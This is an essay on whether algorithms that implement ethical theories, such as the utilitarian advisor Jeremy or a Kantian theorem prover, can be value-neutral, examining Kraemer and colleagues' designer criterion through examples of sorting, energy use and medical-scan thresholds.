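# Can an algorithm that implements an ethical theory be value-neutral?

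## What it means for a program to apply an ethical theory

An ethical theory is a general account of which acts are right and why. Some computer programs apply such a theory. The user describes a choice, and the program works through the options and outputs the verdict that the theory, such as utilitarianism, gives. Machine ethics is the field that builds these programs. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field and found 48 systems, counting both working programs and designs detailed enough to build.

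Philosophers disagree about whether a program that applies an ethical theory is itself value-laden. The program may only work out what follows from values someone else has chosen, as tax software calculates what a citizen owes under a tax code its programmer may detest. Or it may be impossible to write the program without taking a moral stand. Philosophers disagree partly because some define "value-laden" by designers' reasons for writing a program one way rather than another, while others define it by the program's purpose, effects or aim. It is also unclear how much an ethical theory leaves for the programmer to decide.

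An algorithm is a finite sequence of well-defined instructions for solving a problem, such as the method of long division. A decision procedure is a step-by-step method for choosing among options, whether a person or a machine carries it out. A value-judgment is a proposition about how things ought to be, or about what is good, bad, desirable or undesirable, such as "you ought to invite Ben", as opposed to a prediction like "Ben will enjoy the party". Implementing an ethical theory means writing an algorithm whose output should match the theory's verdict on the case entered.

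### Results, duties and expected utility

Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known group of consequentialists, add up the effects on the well-being of everyone the act affects, giving each person's well-being equal weight. Deontologists hold that an act is right when it follows certain duties or rules, and that better results do not by themselves justify breaking one.

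Consequentialists and deontologists often agree about what to do. Tolmeijer and colleagues imagine a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an old man on the subway. A consequentialist approves because sparing the man pain and humiliation outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, while a deontologist approves because people have a duty to help those in distress. They disagree about cases such as killing one person to save five, which is right by a simple utilitarian calculation but which most deontologists forbid.

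The easiest theory to picture as a program is hedonistic act utilitarianism. *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (Rosenqvist, 2020) defines it as the view that an act is right exactly when, and because, nothing else the agent could do would bring about a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act separately. Rule utilitarians apply it to rules, and so may condemn stealing bread for a starving child if a general rule against theft does the most good. *Utilitarianism 2*, a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, splits the hedonistic theory into a claim about value (only pleasure and suffering make a course of events better or worse) and a claim about rightness (an act is wrong when some available alternative has a better outcome). A programmer has to encode both claims, even though a person can accept either without the other.

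Rosenqvist's definition concerns the pleasure that acts in fact produce, and nobody knows that in advance. A program has to work with probabilities, and the usual tool is expected utility, where "utility" is a number for how good an outcome is. Take an option with n possible outcomes. Multiply each outcome's utility u by its probability p, and add up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose a village committee has to choose between the park and the hall for its summer concert. A dry evening in the park has a utility of 10 and a wet one has −5, while the hall has a utility of 5 in any weather. If the chance of a dry evening is 70 per cent, the park's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is higher than the hall's 5. If the chance is only 60 per cent, the park's expected utility falls to 6 − 2 = 4, and the committee should book the hall.

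The formula does not define utility. A hedonist measures it as pleasure minus pain. Programmers who work on life-and-death dilemmas often count survivors, and health economists use other measures. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change the answer. A standard of rightness also does not automatically come with a workable method for meeting it. Utilibot, a household robot that Cloos proposed in 2005, would choose the action with the highest expected utility, but Cloos treated utilitarianism as the criterion for a good decision and not as the process for reaching one, because the full calculation requires too much computing.

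### Jeremy

In 2004 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, two computer scientists and an ethicist, presented Jeremy, a program that gives advice according to hedonistic act utilitarianism. It shares its name with Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders, who thought of ethics as "moral arithmetic". The program's own arithmetic is simple, and *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) sets it out in full.

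Jeremy's user enters a description of an action and the name of a person it would affect. The user then picks one of five levels of pleasure for that person, from very pleasurable through neutral to very displeasurable, and rates its likelihood as very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user repeats this for every person and every action. Jeremy converts the levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the levels of likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For each action, it multiplies each person's two numbers and adds up the products to get the net pleasure. It then shows the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it shows them all, since they are equally right under the theory.

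Suppose Ann has promised to help her neighbour Ben move house on Saturday, but now her daughter Clara wants to go to the seaside. If Ann helps Ben, she thinks she will very likely find the move somewhat unpleasant. Ben will very likely be delighted to have her there, and Clara is somewhat likely to be a little put out. If Ann goes to the seaside, she and Clara will both have a very good time if the weather holds, which is somewhat likely, and Ben will very likely be mildly annoyed.

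| | Help Ben move | Go to the seaside |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Ben | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Clara | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Net pleasure | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Jeremy's advice is to go to the seaside. The sum is an expected utility that allows only two possible outcomes for each person. Either the predicted feeling occurs, or nothing does, which counts as zero.

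Bentham also cared about how long a pleasure lasts, but the input screen that Anderson and colleagues describe has no field for duration. Elsewhere Jeremy's makers give a fuller version of the algorithm, which calculates an action's net pleasure by adding up intensity × duration × probability for everyone affected, with duration measured in days, for example. Suppose Ben's relief at having help, or his annoyance at not having it, would last three days, and everybody else's feelings one. Helping Ben now scores −0.8 + 4.8 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the seaside scores 1.0 − 2.4 + 1.0 = −0.4, so the advice changes from the seaside to helping Ben. With the simpler input screen, Ann would have to include duration in her estimate of intensity, and the five levels give her little room to do that.

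Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a human being, and that an ideal version of Jeremy might do better. It would calculate strictly where people estimate, it would not favour friends, and it could consider every possible action. They add the condition that the machine has the same data a human would need, and most of the difficulty is in meeting it. Jeremy does not make predictions, so Ann has to think of the options and foresee how three people will feel.

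### Programs that follow duties or rules

Ann's promise affected the calculation only through Ben's annoyance, but to a deontologist the promise may matter most. The same team wrote a companion program, W.D., based on the ethics of W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, among them keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. The user of W.D. rates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and the program picks the action with the highest weighted sum. This closely resembles Jeremy, with duties in place of people. But Ross supplied no weights. Anderson and colleagues object that his only advice when duties conflict is to use one's intuition, which lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing.

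They tried to close that gap in a later program, MedEthEx, which advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They gave a learning algorithm ethicists' verdicts on four of the 18 possible cases, and it extracted a principle that covered the rest. Building MedEthEx therefore required moral verdicts about particular cases, which building Jeremy had not.

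A Kantian program can work without numbers. Singh (2022) describes one in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that she built in Isabelle, software for proving theorems. It implements Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which says that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. The input is a maxim, represented as a circumstance, an act and a goal, such as "When short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money." The program tests whether the act would still achieve the goal if everyone adopted the maxim. If everyone made such promises, lenders would stop lending and false promises would no longer get anyone money, so the maxim fails and the act is prohibited. The program classifies acts as "obligatory", "permissible" or "prohibited", and Isabelle can list the facts used in the proof.

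A Kantian program also needs information from its user, who supplies definitions and common-sense assumptions where Ann supplied estimates of pleasure. To prove that lying is wrong, Singh adds the assumption that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. Joking passes the same test because Singh defines a joke as a falsehood whose goal does not require anyone to believe it. The program checks whether an act fits a rule instead of looking for the largest total.

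### From a value-laden output to a value-laden algorithm

Jeremy and Singh's program have moral principles written into them, and most software does not, even software that people rely on to behave well. The philosopher James Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, drew the distinction that the field now uses. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into the way it works. The examples in Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* include cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when the ground is near. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, point out that nobody encoded a duty of honesty in the cash machine; its programmers just made the transactions accurate. An explicit ethical agent, by contrast, represents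 ethical principles or information and works out from them what to do. (Moor's scheme also has room for things that merely have ethical effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and for full ethical agents like adult humans, with consciousness and free will.)

Jeremy is an explicit ethical agent, but it is close to the boundary with implicit ones. Moor expects an explicit agent to find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict, and Jeremy has only one principle. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) also allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

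Tolmeijer and colleagues describe explicit agents as machines with normative premises directly in their programming or reasoning. I doubt this description should persuade any defender of neutrality to change their view. A normative premise sounds very much like a value judgment, but a program can contain a principle without anybody asserting it.

A programmer can implement an ethical theory without accepting it, just as a historian of philosophy can state Bentham's principle without endorsing it. Anderson and colleagues wrote Jeremy, a utilitarian program, although they hold that every ethical theory with a single absolute principle is unacceptable, including Bentham's and Kant's.

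An algorithm may also contain a value-judgment that doesn't appear in the program's output. Software that counts diseased cells in a blood sample prints only a number, but some philosophers find a value-judgment in the threshold at which a cell counts as diseased. The output is therefore a poor guide to whether the algorithm contains value-judgments, and judging Jeremy requires looking at how it gets from its input to its output.

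Ann entered only predictions, such as that Ben will very likely be delighted and that Clara may be a little put out. These could be mistaken, but none is about what anyone ought to do. Jeremy's output, that going to the seaside is the right action, is a value-judgment. Philosophers since David Hume have mostly agreed that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, so something evaluative must have been added to Ann's predictions. Perhaps the algorithm supplied it, in the step that turns the largest total into the right action, or in the choice of 2 and 0.8 as the numbers to multiply. Or perhaps Ann supplied it when she chose to consult a utilitarian program and read its answer as short for "right, if hedonistic act utilitarianism is true". The output alone therefore doesn't settle whether Jeremy's algorithm contains a value-judgment.

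## A definition based on disagreement between designers

Asking whether programmers with different values would have written a program like Jeremy differently may tell us more about its neutrality than examining its output. In *Is there an ethics of algorithms?*, Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson (2011) base a definition on this kind of question. They apply it mainly to medical software, such as programs that count diseased cells, but also use it to argue that a program implementing an ethical theory can be neutral.

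In their introduction, they define two algorithms for the same task as essentially value-laden if nobody can rationally choose between them without considering ethics, openly or tacitly. A few pages later, they say more formally that an algorithm contains an essential value-judgment if and only if, everything else being equal, programmers with different value-judgments "would have a rational reason to design the algorithm differently", or to pick different algorithms for the same problem. The designer criterion is named after this second version.

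Kraemer and colleagues' definition looks circular because it uses the term "value-judgment" to explain what it is for an algorithm to contain a value-judgment. They reply that they have already defined "value-judgment" separately. This reply works. One can define a haunted house as a house with a ghost in it, provided one has said what a ghost is. But their definition of a value-judgment is very broad, which causes problems later.

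### What the terms require

A value-judgment is essential when nobody can design the algorithm without taking a stand on it. A programmer who uses a certain piece of code because a friend wrote it lets a value influence the design, but that value-judgment is not essential, because others could choose the same code on its merits. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, separates the question of whether engineers in fact keep their designs free of human values, given pressures such as the need to make a profit, from the question of whether even a superhuman engineer who felt no such pressure could do so. Even the superhuman engineer could not avoid an essential value-judgment.

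"Everything else being equal" excludes differences that have nothing to do with values. A designer who expects lists to arrive almost in order may choose a different sorting method from one who expects them to be out of order, even if both have the same values. In the abstract of a talk, Martin Peterson states the condition explicitly, saying that the designers are solving the same problem and share the same factual beliefs. He also refers to "compelling reasons", which is stronger than "a rational reason". A programmer who slightly dislikes wasting memory has a reason to write a program that uses less of it, but hardly a compelling one if it takes an extra month.

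A "rational reason" here is one that would justify a choice, whether or not it motivated the person who made it. Ward's *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* draws this distinction with the example of Peter, who becomes a vegetarian to fit in with his friends, although concern for animals would justify the same choice. The designer criterion depends on what people with given values would have reason to do, not on what motivated the programmer, so a program can be value-laden by this test even if its author typed in the first number that seemed sensible. The values need not be good, since a designer with repugnant values can still have a rational reason, given those values, to write a program in a certain way.

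"The same problem" is the hardest phrase to pin down. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg discusses programs that learn general rules from data, and treats choosing an accuracy measure as part of formulating the problem and the later step from data to conclusions as solving it. Sterkenburg concedes that this separation is hard to maintain when designing real systems. It is also hard to maintain for simpler programs. Suppose one designer of a sorting program cares only about speed and another cares about energy use. They are working on the same problem if the problem is to put some names in order, but not if it is to do so with as little energy as possible. The criterion does not settle how much detail belongs to the problem, so anyone can make almost any algorithm count as neutral by writing the disputed value into the task.

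### The bicycle

Kraemer and colleagues model designers as people who assign values to variables to reach a goal. They distinguish four kinds of variable, using a bicycle as their example. The last column here extends their scheme to a program that sorts a list.

| Variable | What it is | Bicycle | Sorting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision variable | Something the designer sets | Diameter of the front wheel; material | Method; amount of spare memory |
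| Objective variable | A result by which the designer judges the design | Weight of the bicycle | Running time; energy use |
| Context variable | A fact the designer cannot change | Density of carbon fibre | Speed of the computer's memory |
| Auxiliary variable | An intermediate result | Weight of one wheel | Number of comparisons in one pass |

The designer can decide that the front wheel will measure 60 cm across, but not that the bicycle will reach 250 km/h, because its top speed results from her other decisions and the laws of physics. The weight of one wheel is only auxiliary because it depends on the diameter she has chosen and because a lighter wheel does not necessarily make a better bicycle. Objectives can be requirements, such as a bicycle weight below 15 kg, or goals to maximise or minimise something, such as making the bicycle as light as possible.

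For Kraemer and colleagues, the designer is free to make ethical choices when she chooses the objectives. A bicycle designer might insist on recycled materials because she values sustainability, or on a design that factories in poor countries can make because she values justice between nations. Finding the wheel size that best meets those objectives is then ordinary engineering, at least when the objectives determine the answer, which they don't for the threshold on a medical scan.

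This limits what "the same problem" can mean. If the objectives are part of the problem, a designer who wants a recycled bicycle and one who wants a light bicycle are solving different problems. The criterion then detects no value-judgment in the choice of objectives, which is where Kraemer and colleagues see room for ethics. The problem therefore has to be defined less specifically, for example as building a bicycle or classifying cells, with at least some of the objectives left open.

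### Where the two wordings come apart

Kraemer and colleagues do not compare their two wordings, and seem to regard them as equivalent. But the wordings can give different answers, because the first depends on whether anyone could choose rationally without ethics, and the second on whether people with different values would have reason to choose differently.

Suppose two route planners for lorries always find the shortest road, but when two roads are equally short, one planner picks the road past the primary school and the other picks the bypass. If the planners are otherwise identical, a programmer has no rational basis for choosing between them except concern for the children, so they are value-laden under the first wording. But utilitarians and deontologists would all pick the bypass. Only someone who wished the children harm would have a reason to program the planner to pick the school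 road, and it is unclear under the second wording whether such a person counts.

The two wordings can also disagree in the other direction when a designer tosses a coin. Suppose two designers have opposite views about which of two errors is worse, and so have reason to write different programs. A third designer doesn't want to take sides and tosses a coin. Philosophers of science call this the randomizer reply, according to which scientists can pick at random when the evidence leaves a choice open, and so need not rely on their values. Ward thinks that people who randomise have declined to justify their choice. If so, the third designer has not chosen rationally between the algorithms, and the two wordings agree after all. But if picking at random can be rational, as it surely is with two identical tins of soup, the program is neutral under the first wording and value-laden under the second.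 Ward also discusses an objection by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, who points out that people have practical reasons for tossing a coin, such as saving time. That may show that values are still involved somewhere, but not that ethical concerns are, which is what the first wording requires.

Another difference is that the first wording mentions only ethical concerns, while the second mentions value-judgments, which include any view about what is desirable. A programmer who prefers one method because it is more elegant, or because it is faster and customers hate waiting, has made a value-judgment without considering ethics. This difference matters for the algorithm that Kraemer and colleagues chose as their example of neutrality.

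### Alphabetical order

Their example of a value-free algorithm is one that puts a finite set of strings, such as names, in alphabetical order. They argue that each input has only one correct output, and that logic alone determines it, with no approximation or interpretation.

This is true only once somebody has fixed the order of the characters. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard codes for the world's writing systems, notes in its rules for sorting text that Germans, French and Swedes order the same characters differently. Swedes traditionally sort v and w as one letter. Dictionaries may follow different rules from phone books, and users disagree about whether capitals should come before small letters. Such conventions could become political, for instance in a town with two official languages and one public register.

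Kraemer and colleagues can answer that the ordering rule is part of the problem the algorithm solves. The answer is fair, since "alphabetical order" means nothing without an alphabet. The string-ordering standard from ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, divides the work in a similar way. It provides tables that fix the order completely and that users can adapt to local rules, but it lets programmers compare strings by any method that gives the same results.

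Ties are not another gap in the original example, because a set contains no duplicates and so no two strings can tie. They can matter in other sorting tasks. When a hospital sorts its waiting list by urgency, a "stable" sorting program keeps equally urgent patients in their order of arrival, while an unstable one may shuffle them. A designer who believes in first come, first served therefore has a reason to insist on stability.

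So the output is unique, but the algorithm may still not be neutral by the designer criterion, because programmers know many ways to produce the same sorted list and may have reasons to prefer one.

### Speed, memory and energy

A real example supports the worry that the criterion is too broad. *Simple Symmetric Sustainable Sorting* (Oehlschlägel, 2024) presents a family of sorting algorithms designed from an explicit list of values, which puts sustainability first and also includes reliability, simplicity and beauty. Oehlschlägel estimates that sorting used as much energy in 2020 as eleven or twelve nuclear power stations produce, though the estimate relies on a 1970s figure for sorting's share of all computing. Citing the climate emergency, Oehlschlägel calls on programmers and teachers to look for better algorithms.

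Oehlschlägel measures a program's footprint by multiplying its running time by the memory it occupies, relative to the size of the data:

footprint = (data memory + spare memory) / data memory × running time

A standard mergesort, which splits a list in two, sorts the halves and merges them, needs as much spare memory as the data take up, so the first factor is 2. Oehlschlägel's Frogsort runs about as fast with half as much spare memory, so its factor is 1.5. Suppose the mergesort takes 10 seconds on some list and Frogsort takes 11. Their footprints are 2 × 10 = 20 and 1.5 × 11 = 16.5. Both programs print the same list, but a designer who cares only about speed has a reason to write the mergesort, while one who wants old computers to stay in use has a reason to write Frogsort.

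Designers with different values sometimes prefer the same program. *A Case for Sustainability and Environment Friendliness in Software Development* (2023) reports that one sorting routine in the programming language Java used 95 to 98 per cent less energy than a generic version of quicksort, a common sorting method. It saved energy mainly by finishing sooner, so a designer who cares about speed and one who cares about the climate would both choose it. However, *Energy Consumption and Performance of Heapsort in Hardware and Software* (Kirkeby, Krabben and colleagues, 2022) reports that a sorting method built into hardware used less energy but took longer than the same method run as software. Here the two designers have reason to disagree, if only about how to implement the method.

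By the second wording, sorting is value-laden. So is almost every other algorithm, since almost every problem has several solutions that use different amounts of resources. Even Jeremy would be value-laden simply because it uses electricity. Kraemer and colleagues hold that many algorithms contain essential value-judgments but that some do not, so they need to answer this objection. They argue only that sorting has a single correct output, and do not consider designers who care about how the program reaches it.

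They could fall back on the first wording. A programmer can rationally choose a sorting method for its speed without considering ethics, so sorting would not be essentially value-laden, even if Oehlschlägel in fact chose on ethical grounds. But a programmer can choose an error threshold the same way, by minimising the total number of mistakes. If Kraemer and colleagues object that this tacitly treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, Oehlschlägel can object that choosing for speed alone tacitly treats emissions as unimportant. Peterson's stricter phrase, "compelling reasons", doesn't help much either. It excludes weak preferences, but saving energy may be a compelling reason for someone who maintains a sorting library that runs on millions of machines.

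Another option is to say that sorting quickly and sorting frugally are different problems. But that makes the objectives part of the problem and, as in the bicycle example, the criterion then leaves out the designer's ethical freedom.

The most promising reply builds on the remark about unique outputs. Kraemer and colleagues could count a difference in design only if it can change what the program outputs for some input. The choice between the mergesort and Frogsort would then not count, while the choice between two cell counters with different thresholds would. But a program could then waste any amount of energy and still qualify as neutral, which someone with Oehlschlägel's concerns will find arbitrary. The restriction is easier to accept for a program like Jeremy, since the dispute about its neutrality is mostly about its advice and not its energy use.

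### Biases that every designer shares

The criterion may also count too few algorithms as value-laden. If all programmers share a bias, none of them will see a reason to write the program differently, and a biased program may count as neutral.

Put like that, the objection misreads the definition. Kraemer and colleagues ask what designers with different value-judgments would have reason to do, and such designers need not exist. Ward, in *Disagreement and Values in Science*, describes a researcher who uses the standard accuracy measure in her field and never thinks of it as a choice. Ward concludes that moral or political values need not have motivated her. By the designer criterion her motives don't matter, and her model is value-laden if someone with other values would have had reason to use another measure. (The criterion differs here from an approach that looks for the actual influence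 of values, such as that of Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, who counts a teacher as not neutral for unconsciously inflating the grades of donors' children.)

Actual disagreement does not prove value-ladenness either. Ward points to psychologists who disagree about whether the simplest explanation of a monkey's behaviour credits it with thoughts about other monkeys' minds. A psychologist who prefers the more modest explanation can defend this idea of simplicity by pointing to successful predictions, without appealing to moral or political values. Programmers may disagree for similar reasons, so polling them is not enough to apply the designer criterion.

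A shared bias is harder to catch when it takes the form of a factual belief. Sterkenburg retells Johnson's example of a sleeping drug that was approved although the trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. As a result, women took doses that were too high. A program that calculates doses of this drug might be written by people who all treat the male body as standard and believe that men and women break down the drug at the same rate. Peterson's version of the criterion holds factual beliefs constant, so it compares these people with a designer who cares more about women's health but shares that belief. She would have no reason to write a different formula. The program therefore contains no essential value-judgment, even if people hold the belief only because nobody thought it worth studying women separately.

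Kraemer and colleagues could reply that the value-judgment belongs to the trials and not to the program. That is consistent, but then the criterion cannot detect values that came to be accepted as facts before the programmer started work. If the criterion also let designers' factual beliefs vary, the dosing program would count as value-laden, but an ordinary dispute about how fast the body clears a drug would also count as a conflict of values.

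For values that everyone holds, the answer depends on which designers count. If they are only the sort of people one might meet, the lorry planners are neutral by the second wording, since everyone would choose the bypass. Kraemer and colleagues don't say which designers they mean. If they included designers with any values, even one who wishes the children harm, the planners would be value-laden again. Including all these designers would by itself make the criterion far too broad, because someone could have an eccentric taste for any sorting method. But if only differences in output count, alphabetical sorting remains neutral. A designer who hates the letter Q may have a reason to leave out names that contain it, but she would then no longer be solving the sorting problem.

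## Error thresholds, and whether users can be left to set them

Alphabetical sorting has one correct output for each input, but reading a medical scan is less clear-cut. Kraemer and colleagues use it as their main example of a value-laden algorithm. Their program estimates how much blood the heart holds at one point in the beat from a magnetic resonance image of a slice through the heart. Blood looks lighter than muscle, so the program labels every pixel lighter than a threshold T as blood and counts those pixels. In a perfect image, any T between the grey of muscle and the grey of blood would give the same count, but real images are noisy and the greys blend at the edges, so a lower T gives a larger volume.

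Suppose 1,000 pixels are clearly blood and another 120 lie in the blurred edge. A high T gives a count of 1,000 and a low T a count of 1,120. If doctors call the chamber enlarged at 1,050 pixels or more, the patient is healthy under the high T and ill under the low one. A patient with a greatly enlarged heart is ill under both. The physics of the scanner doesn't determine the right T, and Kraemer and colleagues observe that engineers typically pick a value that seems reasonable.

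The kind of mistake that T favours depends on the disease. Lowering T produces more false positives (healthy patients diagnosed with the disease) and fewer false negatives (missed cases) if the disease enlarges the chamber, and does the opposite if the disease shrinks it. Kraemer and colleagues note that programmers reuse such components without looking inside them, so the same component can lean towards false positives in one system and false negatives in another. An engineer who writes the component for general use has no moral reason to prefer any particular T. A moral reason arises when somebody builds the component into a test for a particular disease.

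Adjusting T on hearts of known volume until the estimates are right on average is sensible, but it only moves the value judgement to the diagnostic cut-off of 1,050 pixels. Being right on average is also just one kind of accuracy, since an engineer could aim instead never to be far wrong. Sterkenburg describes a similar choice in an early program that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers measured error by squared differences because their method of calculation could not work with a plain count of mistakes. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with ethical and social values. The cut-off for heart disease more clearly involves ethical values, because it affects which patients come to harm.

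### How bad is a missed case?

Suppose a hospital tries two diagnostic thresholds on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show disease.

| | Cautious threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found | 95 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |
| Total mistakes | 185 | 65 |

The strict threshold makes far fewer mistakes, but most people think it worse to miss heart disease than to call a healthy person back for another test. Let a missed case be as bad as m false alarms. The harm is then 5m + 180 with the cautious threshold and 20m + 45 with the strict one. The strict threshold is better if

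20m + 45 < 5m + 180, that is, if m < 9.

A designer who sets m at 4 gets a harm of 200 for the cautious threshold and 125 for the strict one, and chooses the strict one. Another who sets m at 20 gets 280 for the cautious threshold and 445 for the strict one, and chooses the cautious one. More scans would not settle their disagreement. Minimising the number of mistakes amounts to setting m at 1.

The choice of threshold also depends on facts. Suppose the hospital starts screening the general public, of whom only 10 in 1,000 have the disease, and each threshold catches the same share of diseased patients and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones as before. Per 1,000 people, the cautious threshold now misses 0.5 cases and raises 198 false alarms, while the strict one misses 2 cases and raises 49.5 false alarms. The break-even point rises from 9 to 99. The designer who sets m at 20 should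 now switch to the strict threshold, although her values have not changed. Two people who want different thresholds may therefore disagree only about how common the disease is, which is why the designer criterion has to hold everything except values equal.

Kraemer and colleagues say there is no objective fact about which mistake is worse. Their argument does not need a claim that strong. Even if m has a correct value, the designer cannot learn it from the scans and has to make a judgment about it. Better software would remove the problem only if it removed all mistakes. They think that unlikely, partly because of the noise and partly because diagnostic programs are built to find only the abnormalities their designers expected.

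### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were arguing about thresholds long before hospitals had such software. According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers had tried to protect science from the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s by separating how scientists discover ideas from how they justify them. Values could influence discovery, but justification was a matter of reason and evidence alone. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter into justification as well:

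1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value-judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compares two hypotheses: that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People rightly demand more evidence for the first. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence "inductive risk". A program that labels a patient "diseased" runs the same risk, and its threshold sets how strong the evidence must be.

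Rudner was not satisfied with easier arguments, such as that scientists use values to choose what to study, because opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Someone who thinks algorithms are neutral could likewise reply that a company decides to sell heart software before anyone writes it. The threshold is harder to dismiss because the program cannot classify a scan without one. Rudner did not claim that scientists consciously weigh moral consequences, a question he left to psychologists and sociologists.

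Heather Douglas gave the argument its modern form in 2000. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, considers it arguably the strongest case against value-free science and sets out its steps. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everybody else. They would not have these responsibilities if they had no duty to consider the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, because they would then not be responsible for what they do as scientists. They therefore ought to consider those consequences, and when the consequences include harms such as damage to people's health, scientists need values other than the pursuit of truth to weigh those harms.

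Rudner argues that value-judgments are unavoidable, and Douglas argues that scientists have a duty to make them. The designer criterion requires only something like Rudner's conclusion, because it does not involve duties. Douglas's argument applies only where somebody can foresee the harm, so it applies to the team that builds a test for heart disease, but perhaps not to the engineer who wrote a general-purpose component years earlier.

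### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine and is fairly sure that it contains no live virus. Whether the laboratory is sure enough depends on how the vaccine will be used. The evidence might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis that the batch is safe does not specify the use. A general scientific law bears on so many decisions that nobody could work out how serious it would be to accept it wrongly. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people act on those probabilities, though he did not regard this position as fully satisfactory.

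The heart program could follow this advice by printing "probability of disease: 15 per cent" instead of "diseased". The doctor would then supply m. If p is the probability of disease, sending the patient home risks a harm of p × m, and a recall risks a harm of 1 − p. The doctor should recall the patient if

p × m > 1 − p, that is, if p > 1/(1 + m).

A doctor who sets m at 9 recalls everyone whose chance is above 10 per cent, and one who sets it at 4 recalls everyone above 20 per cent. Only the first recalls a patient with a 15 per cent chance, but both can use the same program. Kraemer and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, saying that an algorithm can become "less value-laden" by estimating its own reliability, as some weather forecasts do. The word "less" fits awkwardly with their definition, under which an algorithm either contains an essential value-judgment or doesn't.

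Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15 per cent, and could be wrong about that too. Brown adds that reporting a probability for the probability only repeats the problem, though he allows that less may be at stake each time. This objection isn't decisive, because a skater can be fairly confident that the ice will hold without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence. But this answer works better for people than for programs. Sterkenburg distinguishes having a probability from providing one when building a model. A program has no confidence of its own to report, and somebody has to choose the formula that turns pixels into 15 per cent.

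A stronger objection, which Brown reports, is that the decisions scientists make along the way are too many and too complicated to pass on to somebody else. In the heart program, these include the filter that cleans up the image, the threshold T and the choice of past patients to compare with the new one. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that none of this matters if the final numbers are right. Of the patients the program gives a 15 per cent chance of being ill, 15 in 100 should turn out to be ill, and a hospital can check this.

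But two programs can both pass this check and still suit different values. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Program X gives 500 patients a 4 per cent chance of disease and the other 500 a 16 per cent chance. Program Y gives 900 patients a 5 per cent chance and 100 patients a 55 per cent chance. All these figures are accurate, and each program's figures add up to 100 ill patients. Doctors who follow the rule above will do the following amounts of harm, measured in false alarms:

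| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who sets m at 4 | 400 (recalls nobody, misses 100) | 225 (recalls 100, misses 45) |
| Doctor who sets m at 20 | 820 (recalls 500, misses 20) | 900 (recalls everybody) |

The first doctor is better off with Y and the second with X. A team that can build only one program has a moral reason to choose one over the other, even though neither contains a threshold for disease. If the team could build both, doctors could use the two numbers together and would do at least as well as with either alone. So Jeffrey's reply works best when information is easy to get.

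Other critics doubt that handing over probabilities is always responsible. Brown cites a principle against "passing the buck", which holds that experts can do harm by withholding a judgment that others need. The more carefully scientists hedge, the less they tell the people who have to decide, and how far to hedge depends partly on what those people stand to lose. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value-judgments. Doctors face a version of the problem whenever they look at a scan, and uncertainty is much harder to express in an image than in a diagnosis. Kraemer and colleagues warn that three-dimensional images of organs look like photographs, although they depend on many thresholds that the doctor never sees.

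Some programs cannot leave the decision to users. Johnson compares software that detects people to switch on an office light with software that detects them so that a self-driving car doesn't hit them. The car needs a threshold for deciding whether to brake. Johnson considers whether an algorithm could still be called neutral if we looked only at the step that updates probabilities on fixed evidence. She thinks this restricted ideal might be defensible, but that programs confined to it would be of very little use.

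### Do ethical theories take sides?

Kraemer and colleagues suggest that the main ethical theories favour different thresholds. They say a doctor with deontological views wants to protect the individual patient and so will accept more false alarms. They associate consequentialism with the attitude of a scientist collecting statistics, who wants clean data because sound science benefits the most people in the long run, and so will accept more missed cases.

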